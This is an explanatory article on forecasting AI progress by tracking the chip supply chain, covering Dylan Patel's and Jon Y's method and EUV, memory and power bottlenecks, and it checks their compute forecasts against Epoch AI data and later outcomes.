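# Forecasting AI progress by tracking the semiconductor supply chain

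## What Patel and Jon Y proposed, and how AI chips are made

Some analysts forecast AI progress by counting what AI runs on: the machines that print chips, the chips themselves, memory, data centers and power plants. Dylan Patel and Jon Y demonstrated this approach on 2 October 2024, in an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that ran more than two hours. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about the chip industry. Jon Y, who keeps his surname and face private, makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel about semiconductors and Asian business history.

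Patel and Jon Y reason that better AI models need more compute, the computing power available to train and run them. Compute requires hardware and buildings that take months or years to make, so companies have to order the hardware and start construction long before they can train a model with it. An observer who tracks these orders and building sites can therefore estimate how much compute will exist in a year or two, even if the companies have announced nothing.

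Neither man set this out as a procedure. They used it, fast and with a good deal of swearing, on whatever the host asked them. But the same four steps keep turning up in the conversation:

1. Count capacity. The largest training cluster in 2024 held about 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip most AI runs on). Patel expected 300,000 to 500,000 in 2025, because he could see the data centres going up.
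2. Find the bottleneck, meaning the input whose supply limits total output at a given time. In 2023 it was a packaging process at one Taiwanese company. Patel warned against treating any bottleneck as permanent: relieve it, and output may grow by only 10 or 20% before something else runs short.
3. Convert the capacity into compute and divide it among developers. By Patel's count Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had made close to six million chips of its current generation in two years. A cluster of 100,000 was under 2% of that, so what mattered to him was how many chips any one company could gather in one place.
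4. Infer what models trained on that compute will be able to do, and what follows for the balance between countries.

There is less evidence for the later steps of the forecast. Permits and invoices help with the counting, but they don't show what AI will be able to do. Jon Y objected during the episode that the whole forecast depended on GPT-5, then unreleased, turning out to be good.

### From a lithography machine to a data centre

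The chain starts in the Netherlands with ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools at commercial scale. These tools print the finest patterns on a chip. Each tool drops beads of tin and hits each bead three times with a laser, so that the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct this light to a mask, which acts as a stencil of the circuit, and then focus it onto a wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, his return to the podcast in March 2026, Patel priced one tool at $300 million to $400 million. More than ten thousand suppliers contribute to it. ASML builds each tool, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes and puts it together again, which takes many months. Patel also uses the number of EUV tools to estimate a ceiling on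 AI compute for 2030.

The customer that matters most for AI is TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's leading chips. It installs the tools in its chip factories, called fabs, where each wafer goes through the same steps many times. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, exposes it to light, etches material away or deposits more, cleans it and begins the next layer. On N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre node, or generation of chip manufacturing, a wafer goes through about 70 layers of lithography, 20 of them with EUV. A newer node fits more transistors on a chip and uses less power for each. Patel estimates that power per transistor fell by about 20% from the 5-nanometre generation to the 3-nanometre one. Power is scarce in data centres, so AI developers want the newest node they can get.

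With so many steps, small errors compound. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield. Jon Y gave the example of a thousand steps, each 98 or 99% successful, which he thought would leave a yield of 40%. In fact, even at 99% a step, only about one chip in 23,000 would work. For a 40% yield, each step would have to succeed about 99.91% of the time.

A finished processor is of little use without memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. By Patel's figures, a stack of the newest kind moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of the chip's edge would move at most 128 gigabytes a second. But HBM takes three or four times as much wafer as ordinary memory to hold the same data. TSMC then joins the processor and HBM in one unit using a packaging process called CoWoS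 (chip on wafer on substrate), which was the bottleneck in 2023.

Server makers put the packaged chips into machines. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, usually sits in a server of eight, while its successor, Blackwell, mostly comes in racks of 72. The racks go into a data centre, which needs a grid connection or its own generators, transformers to bring the voltage down, and cooling. The big cloud companies deliver more than 900 megawatts of every gigawatt to the chips, according to Patel, but a converted cryptocurrency site in Texas with 300 megawatts of generation could deliver only 180 to 200.

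The links in the supply chain differ widely in lead time, the delay between ordering something and having it in use. Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years and a data centre less than one, and Amazon has built some data centres in eight months. Power equipment can take longer than the building around it, and part of Google's 2026 spending went on deposits for gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029. These are one analyst's round numbers, given in conversation, but fabs would still take longer than data centres if the numbers were somewhat wrong. Lead times also limit how far ahead the method can forecast. A fab that will make chips in 2028 has to be under construction by early 2027, when a data centre opening in 2028 may not have a foundation yet.

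Forecasters measure this chain's output in several units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Chips are rated in FLOP per second, and training runs are measured in total FLOP. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full capacity for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Real clusters fall well short. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) describes a run at the Chinese company ByteDance that used 40% of its chips' capacity when running normally, and 30% once some of the chips had slowed down and held up the rest.

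An H100-equivalent is a unit for measuring any set of AI chips, equal to the computing power of one H100. Patel expected one cluster in 2025 to have 300,000 to 500,000 chips, each two to three times as fast as an H100, so he called them a million H100-equivalents. A gigawatt of capacity means AI hardware that draws one gigawatt when running. This excludes cooling and other losses, for which Patel adds 20 to 30%. His rule of thumb is that an H100 accounts for 1,200 to 1,400 watts with everything around it, so a gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 to 800,000 H100s, or about 500,000 of the later and faster Blackwells. A gigawatt therefore provides more computing power with each generation of chips.

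### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the information Patel uses is public. He estimates data-centre capacity from companies' land purchases, permit applications and deposits on turbines. He also reads the quarterly earnings reports of chipmakers and their suppliers, as he has since he was 18. Since 2022 he has gone to about 40 technical conferences a year, some on subjects as narrow as the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, because people in one layer of the industry know things that people two layers away do not. He also has direct access to companies. About ten minutes into the 2024 episode, he left to take a call from Nvidia about its chips and margins.

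Pictures of buildings also help. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling capacity sets a rough ceiling on the computing inside. On one Google campus, Patel and colleagues identified the cooling towers and the water pipes that connect three buildings, and estimated that this system can remove close to 200 megawatts of heat. SemiAnalysis combines such clues in a model that tracks and forecasts, quarter by quarter, the power of more than 5,000 data centres.

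Orders further up the supply chain can reveal a deal. In the third quarter of 2025, Patel's data showed planned output of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, jumping several times within six weeks. He concluded that much of the increase was for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that Anthropic's staff had spotted the coming shortage before Google's management did. The jump appears in his data, but the account of who noticed what is his own reconstruction, which he called "the narrative I've spun myself".

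One inference from the 2024 episode has since been tested. Patel said he believed that Microsoft and its partner OpenAI had worked out how to train one model across several data centres at once. When the host asked how he knew, Patel cited "their actions". Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre-optic companies, including Lumen and Zayo, and permits showed people digging between particular data centres. He concluded, with what he called fairly high accuracy, that Microsoft was connecting five regions, each with many data centres.

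Joint training across sites was a good explanation for Microsoft's fibre purchase, because training needs fast connections between chips. In the usual method, each chip works on its own slice of the data, and then all of them have to pool their results before any can go on, so a slow connection anywhere leaves the rest idle. Distance also adds delay. Patel and colleagues put the round trip between the American coasts at 43 milliseconds at the speed of light in glass, before any equipment adds to it. An ordinary cloud business runs many small separate jobs and has much less need for enormous direct links between sites. But Microsoft might also have wanted the links to copy data or to send customers' requests to sites with idle chips.

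Thirteen months later, Microsoft confirmed the main point. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* announced that it had connected its new data centres in those two places to train models jointly, with more sites to follow, and had deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre. The two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire, and Wisconsin was among the places Patel had listed in 2024. The rival explanation was also partly right, since Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that also shifts different kinds of work between sites to keep the chips busy. Patel is still the only source for the five regions and the $10 billion.

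Patel could not tell from permits how well training one model across several sites would work. When the host asked whether it would waste 20% of the compute or 50%, Patel replied that for this "you need the secrets". It is also unclear how soon developers will depend on this kind of training. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, concludes in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first.

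### What outsiders can check

"In some ways, nobody knows the whole stack," Jon Y told the host. Specialists have praised his knowledge of fields outside their own, with an etching specialist complimenting him on lithography and lithography specialists on packaging. Toolmakers do not know exactly how TSMC runs their tools, nor does TSMC know exactly how the toolmakers tune them. Much of the craft has never been written down. Jon Y described engineers who know only etching and teach it to apprentices in person, a tradition that continued in Taiwan but faded in America when apprentices stopped coming. Forecasters can therefore get quantities more easily than rates. The number of machines a fab has bought will leak out sooner or later, but its yield is among its most closely guarded secrets and matters just as much to the number of chips it makes.

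The other obstacle is that SemiAnalysis, whose newsletter has more than 318,000 subscribers, sells its detailed data to clients. In March 2026 Patel said that about 60% of his business came from industry, including AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, and that hedge funds supplied 40% of revenue. When the host asked him how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027, he answered, "Buy my data." The chapter of *Multi-Datacenter Training* on Microsoft's and OpenAI's plans is also available only to paying subscribers.

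Patel has a strong reason to be accurate, because clients who trade on his numbers will drop a supplier who is often wrong. But this gives him no reason to let the public check his record. SemiAnalysis has written that its client data predicted Oracle's deals many months before they were announced. That may be true, but a firm chooses which of its old forecasts to advertise, and only its clients can count the wrong ones. Patel is also close to the companies he covers. The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026) recounts that Nvidia once briefly shut him out of its events because he had published its plans, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised him from the stage in March 2026. Days later Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's next chip, which is evidence of his independence, though readers without a subscription have to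 take most of the underlying data on trust.

Epoch AI offers a public alternative, an open dataset that estimates sales of the main AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. It also publishes the code for several of these estimates. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the AI computing revenue that the company reports each quarter ($102 billion in total for the year to January 2025), splits it between chip models with the help of management's remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. Google does not disclose its chip volumes, so Epoch AI estimates them from the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, and an estimate of what each TPU costs to make.

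Huang later disclosed that Nvidia had shipped four million chips of the H100's generation, Hopper, and three million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is somewhat high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell. Epoch AI reports the mismatch and doesn't try to explain it away. Huang's figures also make Patel's estimate of "close to six million" Hoppers by the end of 2024 look too high. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold about a million of the main Chinese version that year, and adding those to Huang's total, which covers a longer period, gives only about five million.

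The two sources are not fully independent, however. Epoch AI draws some of its price estimates from SemiAnalysis and takes its Huawei volumes directly from outside analysts, so an error in the private data could carry over into the public data. Sales figures also come late, because they cover only chips that have already shipped. Anyone making a forecast for 2028 still has to work forward from fabs and machines.

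## Estimating how much computing power can be built

To work forward from machines to gigawatts, a forecaster needs three numbers for every input: how much of it the industry can supply in a year, what share of that goes to AI, and how much of it one gigawatt of AI hardware takes. The scarcest input sets the total:

gigawatts per year = the smallest value, over all inputs, of (yearly supply × AI's share ÷ amount needed per gigawatt)

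If the industry has enough packaging for 30 gigawatts of computing power but enough memory for only 20, it can build only 20. In March 2026, Patel estimated how many gigawatts the supply of EUV tools would allow, because he expects them to be the scarcest input by 2028 or 2029.

### From EUV tools to gigawatts

Patel starts from one gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell. He estimates that making them takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the older 5-nanometre node and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the memory chips stacked to make HBM. At 20 EUV passes each, the N3 wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million passes, so the other 176,000 wafers must average about five each.

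He assumes that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt. Fabs already have 250 to 300 of these tools, and he adds 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and more each year after that, rising to about 100 in 2030. That makes roughly 700 tools, enough for 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. He expected America to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is about a quarter of Patel's yearly maximum.

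Patel's wafer count is consistent with other work from his firm, SemiAnalysis. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that about 109,000 N3 wafers would yield 700,000 Rubin GPUs. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would yield about 350,000 GPUs, which leaves about 2,800 watts for each GPU and everything around it. This is plausible, since Patel's figure for Blackwell was 2,000 watts. But both estimates come from SemiAnalysis and could share an error.

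Patel warned that AI will not get all 700 tools, since phones, laptops and ordinary servers need EUV as well. For simplicity he also ignored gains in tool speed and kept the chip design fixed. And he counted tools delivered during 2030 as if they worked all year, although installing one takes months. Changing these assumptions moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumptions | Gigawatts per year |
|---|---|
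| Patel's: 700 tools, 75 wafers an hour, all for AI | 200 |
| AI gets half of the tools' output | 100 |
| Tools average 100 wafers an hour | about 270 |
| Both of these changes | about 135 |
| Only the 600 tools installed before 2030 count | about 170 |

Tool speed is the main concern in this estimate. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* gives a specified speed of 260 wafers an hour for a recent model, and about 330 by 2031. Patel's figure of 75 is an average for a fleet that includes much older machines. ASML also quotes its speeds at a fixed dose of light, and many layers take longer because they need a larger dose. These differences probably explain part of the gap. If the true average were 100, the effect would be the same as adding 230 tools, which is more than two years of ASML's output at Patel's rate for 2030.

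A new chip design can change how many gigawatts of AI chips can be built much more than it changes their total computing power. AI chips draw roughly one watt per square millimetre, according to Patel, and better cooling might allow two. A gigawatt would then need about half as much processor silicon, but each chip might be only 20% faster. Memory could change too, as manufacturers hope to build DRAM in vertical layers by about 2030, which would yield far more memory from each EUV pass.

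The 700 EUV tools would not be enough by themselves, either. Each gigawatt takes 55,000 N3 wafers, so 200 gigawatts a year would take 11 million. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres, for all uses, in the year to August 2025. The industry would therefore have to more than triple its most advanced production, and build the fabs for it, before EUV tools could become the only limit.

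### How the bottleneck moved

According to Patel, data centres and power became the bottleneck after the CoWoS shortage of 2023. Packaging was comparatively easy to expand. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later.

By March 2026 the shortage had moved to the chips themselves. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to N3 in the same year, and phone and laptop processors were already using it. Chiam and colleagues reported that TSMC could not simply make more N3 wafers because it was short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold a fab's tools. Memory makers had the same problem. Patel expects clean rooms to be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and EUV tools after that.

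Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) allows a partial check of Patel's sequence of bottlenecks. It estimates how much packaging, HBM and advanced logic (processor wafers from the newest nodes) went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. The four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, so Epoch AI places the packaging bottleneck in that period, more than a year later than Patel does. Epoch AI says the memory bottleneck began in 2025, when Patel considers power the bottleneck, and expects it to last through 2027.

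The two accounts conflict less than the dates suggest. Epoch AI's series starts in 2024, too late to show a shortage in 2023, but its documentation describes all three components as in tight supply since 2023. The series also leaves out buildings and electricity. One company could have been short of memory in 2025 while another had chips but no data centre ready for them.

A high share is also weak evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI calculates the four companies' share of HBM by dividing their purchases by an estimate of the market's size in dollars. That share jumped in early 2025 partly because new American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers. Customers' behavior is better evidence. Some reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the largest memory maker, and even for its EUV tools.

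The two estimates of AI's share of advanced logic wafers can both be right, because they cover different chips, manufacturing processes and years. Epoch AI finds that the four companies used about 11% of these wafers in 2024 and 2025. It counts only AI processors, and its total includes the 5-nanometre generation as well as N3. Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of N3 wafers at just under 60% in 2026, the year when AI chips moved to N3. They also count the ordinary processors and networking chips that sit beside the AI processors.

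### When a shortage has a way round it

When AI used 11% of logic wafers, AI companies could easily get more by outbidding phone makers, without anyone building a new fab. They could not do this with CoWoS or HBM, which had almost no other buyers. In the SemiAnalysis model, AI takes 86% of N3 wafers in 2027, which would leave few other buyers to outbid for logic wafers too.

Some chip capacity can still be moved from phones to AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 would make the 700,000 Rubin GPUs mentioned above, or about two gigawatts' worth. Memory is harder to reassign. A 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free ordinary DRAM equal in capacity to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM takes more wafer area per bit, so converting the freed wafers would meet only 20 to 27% of that demand. Ordinary DRAM has also become so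 expensive that memory makers earn about as much from it as from HBM, so they have little reason to switch.

Data centres have far more alternatives for power. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, and together they can produce about 60 gigawatts of capacity a year. But Patel tracks 16 suppliers of gas generation in all, whose products include converted aircraft engines, ship engines and fuel cells, and data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them. Batteries or seldom-used plants could also cover the few hours a year when demand on the American grid peaks, which would free perhaps 20% of its capacity, though he admits the regulation would be difficult.

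Most of these options cost more than a large turbine, but AI companies can afford them. Patel puts the full cost of running an H100 at $1.40 an hour, and says doubling the price of power would raise that to $1.50. That increase is about right, since an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. A shortage of electricians is harder to fix quickly with money. One 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas had about 5,000 people working on it, and at that rate 100 gigawatts would need more than 400,000. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects builders to have whole sections of data centres assembled in Asian factories.

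Older fabs, which can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV, are a poorer substitute for newer ones than their chips' arithmetic speeds suggest. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, about a third of the Blackwell's rate of a little over 1,000 trillion. When the podcast's host asked why the industry could not return to 7-nanometre chips, Patel replied that this comparison ignores the time chips spend moving data. Data travels at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack and about a tenth of that between racks. Large models run on many chips at once (the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 160 to serve one of its models), and using less capable chips means sending more data over the slow links.

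Patel's evidence is that Blackwell runs some Chinese models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper, although their rated performance differs by only a factor of two or three. This is an odd example for his case, because both chips are made on the same process node. It shows that networking and packaging matter a great deal, but a new 7-nanometre chip could copy some of those improvements, as Patel concedes. He thinks old fabs might come back into use if compute becomes valuable enough. Their chips would still need HBM, so they would do little to relieve a memory shortage.

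Patel argues that ordinary DRAM would be a poor substitute in AI chips because it is too slow to keep the processors busy. He also doubts that customers want slow models. He estimates that Anthropic could have served its Opus 4.6 model at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price on the hardware it already had, but it chose not to.

### Why suppliers expand late

Memory makers lost money in 2023, when prices were low, and decided not to build new fabs. SemiAnalysis began warning in 2024 that models that reason at length would need much more memory, because a chip has to store data about all the text the model has read and written so far. Patel estimates that prices took a year to reflect this, and that memory makers took another three to six months to start building. The new fabs will provide little manufacturing space before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron, an American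 memory maker, has bought a Taiwanese fab that made older chips.

TSMC was also slow to increase its spending. The AI boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. Patel blames skepticism that grows at each step up the supply chain. AI developers ask for a certain amount, Nvidia plans for a little less, and some suppliers further up plan for half.

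That may be true, but the suppliers also have different incentives. By Patel's numbers, a gigawatt costs about $50 billion and needs 3.5 EUV tools, so each missing tool holds back about $14 billion of AI hardware a year. ASML earns at most $400 million from selling that tool, and is left with an empty factory if demand collapses. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that customers' forecasts can change before ASML delivers the machines. An AI company that wants suppliers to build sooner therefore has to take on some of their risk. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* reports that customers have begun to do this by backing their orders with down payments.

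### How the supply forecasts have done

In October 2024 Patel predicted that things such as transformers and cooling would limit AI in 2025 and 2026, and added, "Fabs will be in 2026-27." He was right that fabs would become a limit. By March 2026 a shortage of clean rooms was limiting both N3 and memory, and Epoch AI's later work supports the claim about memory. But he expected the shortage to start later than it did. He said that TSMC was "definitely there" for 2025 and 2026, and that data centres would still be a tighter limit than chips in 2026.

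In the same conversation, he said AI could use 60 to 80% of TSMC's most advanced nodes by 2028, meaning the 2-nanometre generation and its successors. AI's estimated share of N3 reached the bottom of that range two years early, but N3 is an older node and the estimate comes from his own firm's model, so it doesn't confirm the forecast.

ASML's output is easier to check. The company shipped 48 EUV tools in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments*. Patel forecast 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and, even with "very aggressive" expansion, a little over 100 a year by 2030. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 low-NA tools, the standard kind of EUV machine. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which Morningstar calculates would raise capacity to 85 and then 110. So Patel was slightly high for 2026, unless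 his 70 included the newer high-NA machines, and slightly low for 2027. If the 2028 expansion goes ahead, ASML will reach his 2030 figure two years early.

He seems to have underestimated how much ASML could produce in its existing factories. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is cutting the time to build and test a tool from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If parts arrive in time, the same factories can build about 40% more tools. ASML also sells upgrades that make installed tools faster. Nordqvist reports that servicing and upgrades together brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

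All this raises Patel's ceiling only a little, because most of the tools that will be running in 2030 already exist or were in his count. If ASML made 110 tools a year from 2028 to 2030, that would add about 50 to his total, enough for about 14 gigawatts a year.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said on 14 October that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet customers' needs, and that the company was looking for ways to exceed the extra 30% planned for 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already want to order for 2029 and 2030. This fits Patel's expectation that EUV tools will become the bottleneck around 2028, but doesn't confirm it, since buyers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need.

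Patel projected that rising memory prices might cut worldwide smartphone sales from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, a drop of 27%, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Memory for an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50, but at March 2026 prices it cost about $150, and cheap phones have thinner margins to absorb such a rise. In the same month, Chiam and colleagues, writing for Patel's own firm, took a 10 to 15% fall in consumer shipments as their base case. Nobody can check either forecast until the full-year figures come out in early 2027.

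## From computing power to AI progress

Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year is for the whole world. To forecast what one AI company will release, an analyst has to estimate how much of the world's compute that company controls, how much of its share goes into a single training run, and how good the resulting model will be.

### From the world's chips to one model

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them would have been running by then if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

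OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at that date. Epoch AI converts this into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15% of the world's working total, by assuming a mix of chip models. The evidence on other developers is thinner. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had a million or more H100-equivalents, based partly on an internal OpenAI memo about Anthropic, and that Elon Musk's xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it rents much of that to customers and uses some of the rest to recommend content. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gets slightly less than half of Google's compute.

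These shares change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's compute and kept growing at those relative rates, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's, so a forecaster can't extrapolate a leading developer's recent growth for long.

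A developer then divides its compute between research, training and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Of that, $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Serving users cost another $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, so final training runs made up about 7% of the total. That share could change a lot. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, the leading company spends about 20% of its compute on training runs and 35% on experiments.

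The last step is to multiply by running time and by the share of the chips' capacity that a real run uses. OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each and 40% use, they would perform 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year, and 7% of that is 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took only 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, with a range from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The gap is partly because the 7% covered several models.

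The rest was OpenAI's choice. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. In 2024 the podcast's host assumed it would do so again, but GPT-5 used about three times as much as GPT-4, and less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Counting every chip correctly would not have let an analyst predict this.

### The cluster and the gigawatt site

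No single site came close to the million H100-equivalents that Patel had predicted for the largest cluster at the end of 2025. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records in late December 2025 was the campus Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 470,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure 80% of the time, and even 1.3 times the New Carlisle estimate is well short of a million. Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, was due to pass a million in July 2026. By November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put it at 1.5 million.

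But Patel had said that his number depended on "whether it's one site or many", and he called "one cluster" a wishy-washy definition. By Epoch AI's figures, Microsoft's Atlanta site had 370,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the linked site in Wisconsin had no working capacity until 2026. The pair was due to reach about 1.2 million in June 2026. The total for the end of 2025 comes near Patel's figure only if one adds up all four large sites that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI, which had 980,000 between them, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained one model on all four. The forecast was therefore about six months early, whether one counts the largest site or Microsoft's linked pair.

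His forecast of a one-gigawatt site in 2026 was more accurate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle's computing hardware could draw 1,037 megawatts by November, and Colossus 2's could draw 946. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Because two sites are close to one gigawatt, Patel was probably right about the year. He was describing Microsoft's plans, though, so he was wrong about the owner. Microsoft's Wisconsin site is due to become the largest, at about 2,260 megawatts, but not until 2028.

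### Could one model get 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP?

Patel also thought that 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP was "very possible" for one model in 2028 or 2029. He was counting initial training, later training, the generation of synthetic data and some of the compute used to run the model. The host said this was a million times more than GPT-4, then said 100,000 times. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which makes the ratio about 50,000.

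The hardware needed is easy to work out:

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 40% use × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per H100 per year

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ (1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup>) ≈ 80 million H100s for a year

Epoch AI's unit is based on a higher speed for the H100, almost 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. This is the chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed and 40% use, 40 million H100s would be enough. But DeepSeek used only about 22% of its chips' rated speed when it trained its V3 model in 8-bit arithmetic. At that level of use, the requirement would go back up to about 70 million.

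The world had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI finds this slowdown statistically insignificant and suggests that it may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock will reach roughly 140 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and 350 million a year later.

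On those numbers, a 10<sup>30</sup> model in 2028 is very unlikely, because at the start of that year it would need about half the AI chips in existence. In 2029, the same 70 to 80 million chips would be about 13% of the year's average stock, so a developer with a quarter of the world's compute would have to use about half of it on one model. Patel's broad definition makes this more plausible than it would be for a final training run alone, but the developer would also need compute to serve its customers.

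Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips improves by about 49% a year, so spending would also have to rise by about 70% a year for new compute to grow 2.5-fold annually. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026. If it then grew by 70% a year, it would be nearly $3 trillion in 2028.

Extrapolating from past training runs gives a slightly later date. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a run 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's would happen in 2030. This trend is uncertain because developers now disclose so little about training.

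### Why more compute doesn't always mean a better model

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models, had been the main source of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. About 8,000 H100s could perform that many operations in a year, and Anthropic had a million or more at the end of 2025. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

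Outside data support him. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that one scale can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI bases its capabilities index on this method:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP, estimated) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 |
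| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145 |

Models that use more compute do not always score higher. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out a month apart, and Grok 4 scored slightly lower despite using nearly eight times as much compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, beat GPT-4 by 19 points with a fifth of the compute. Some of the compute estimates could be off by a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to mean that scores simply rise with compute.

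*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with a sixth of the compute. Training compute grows slightly more slowly, at fivefold a year, so a forecast based only on chips leaves out about half of what drives progress.

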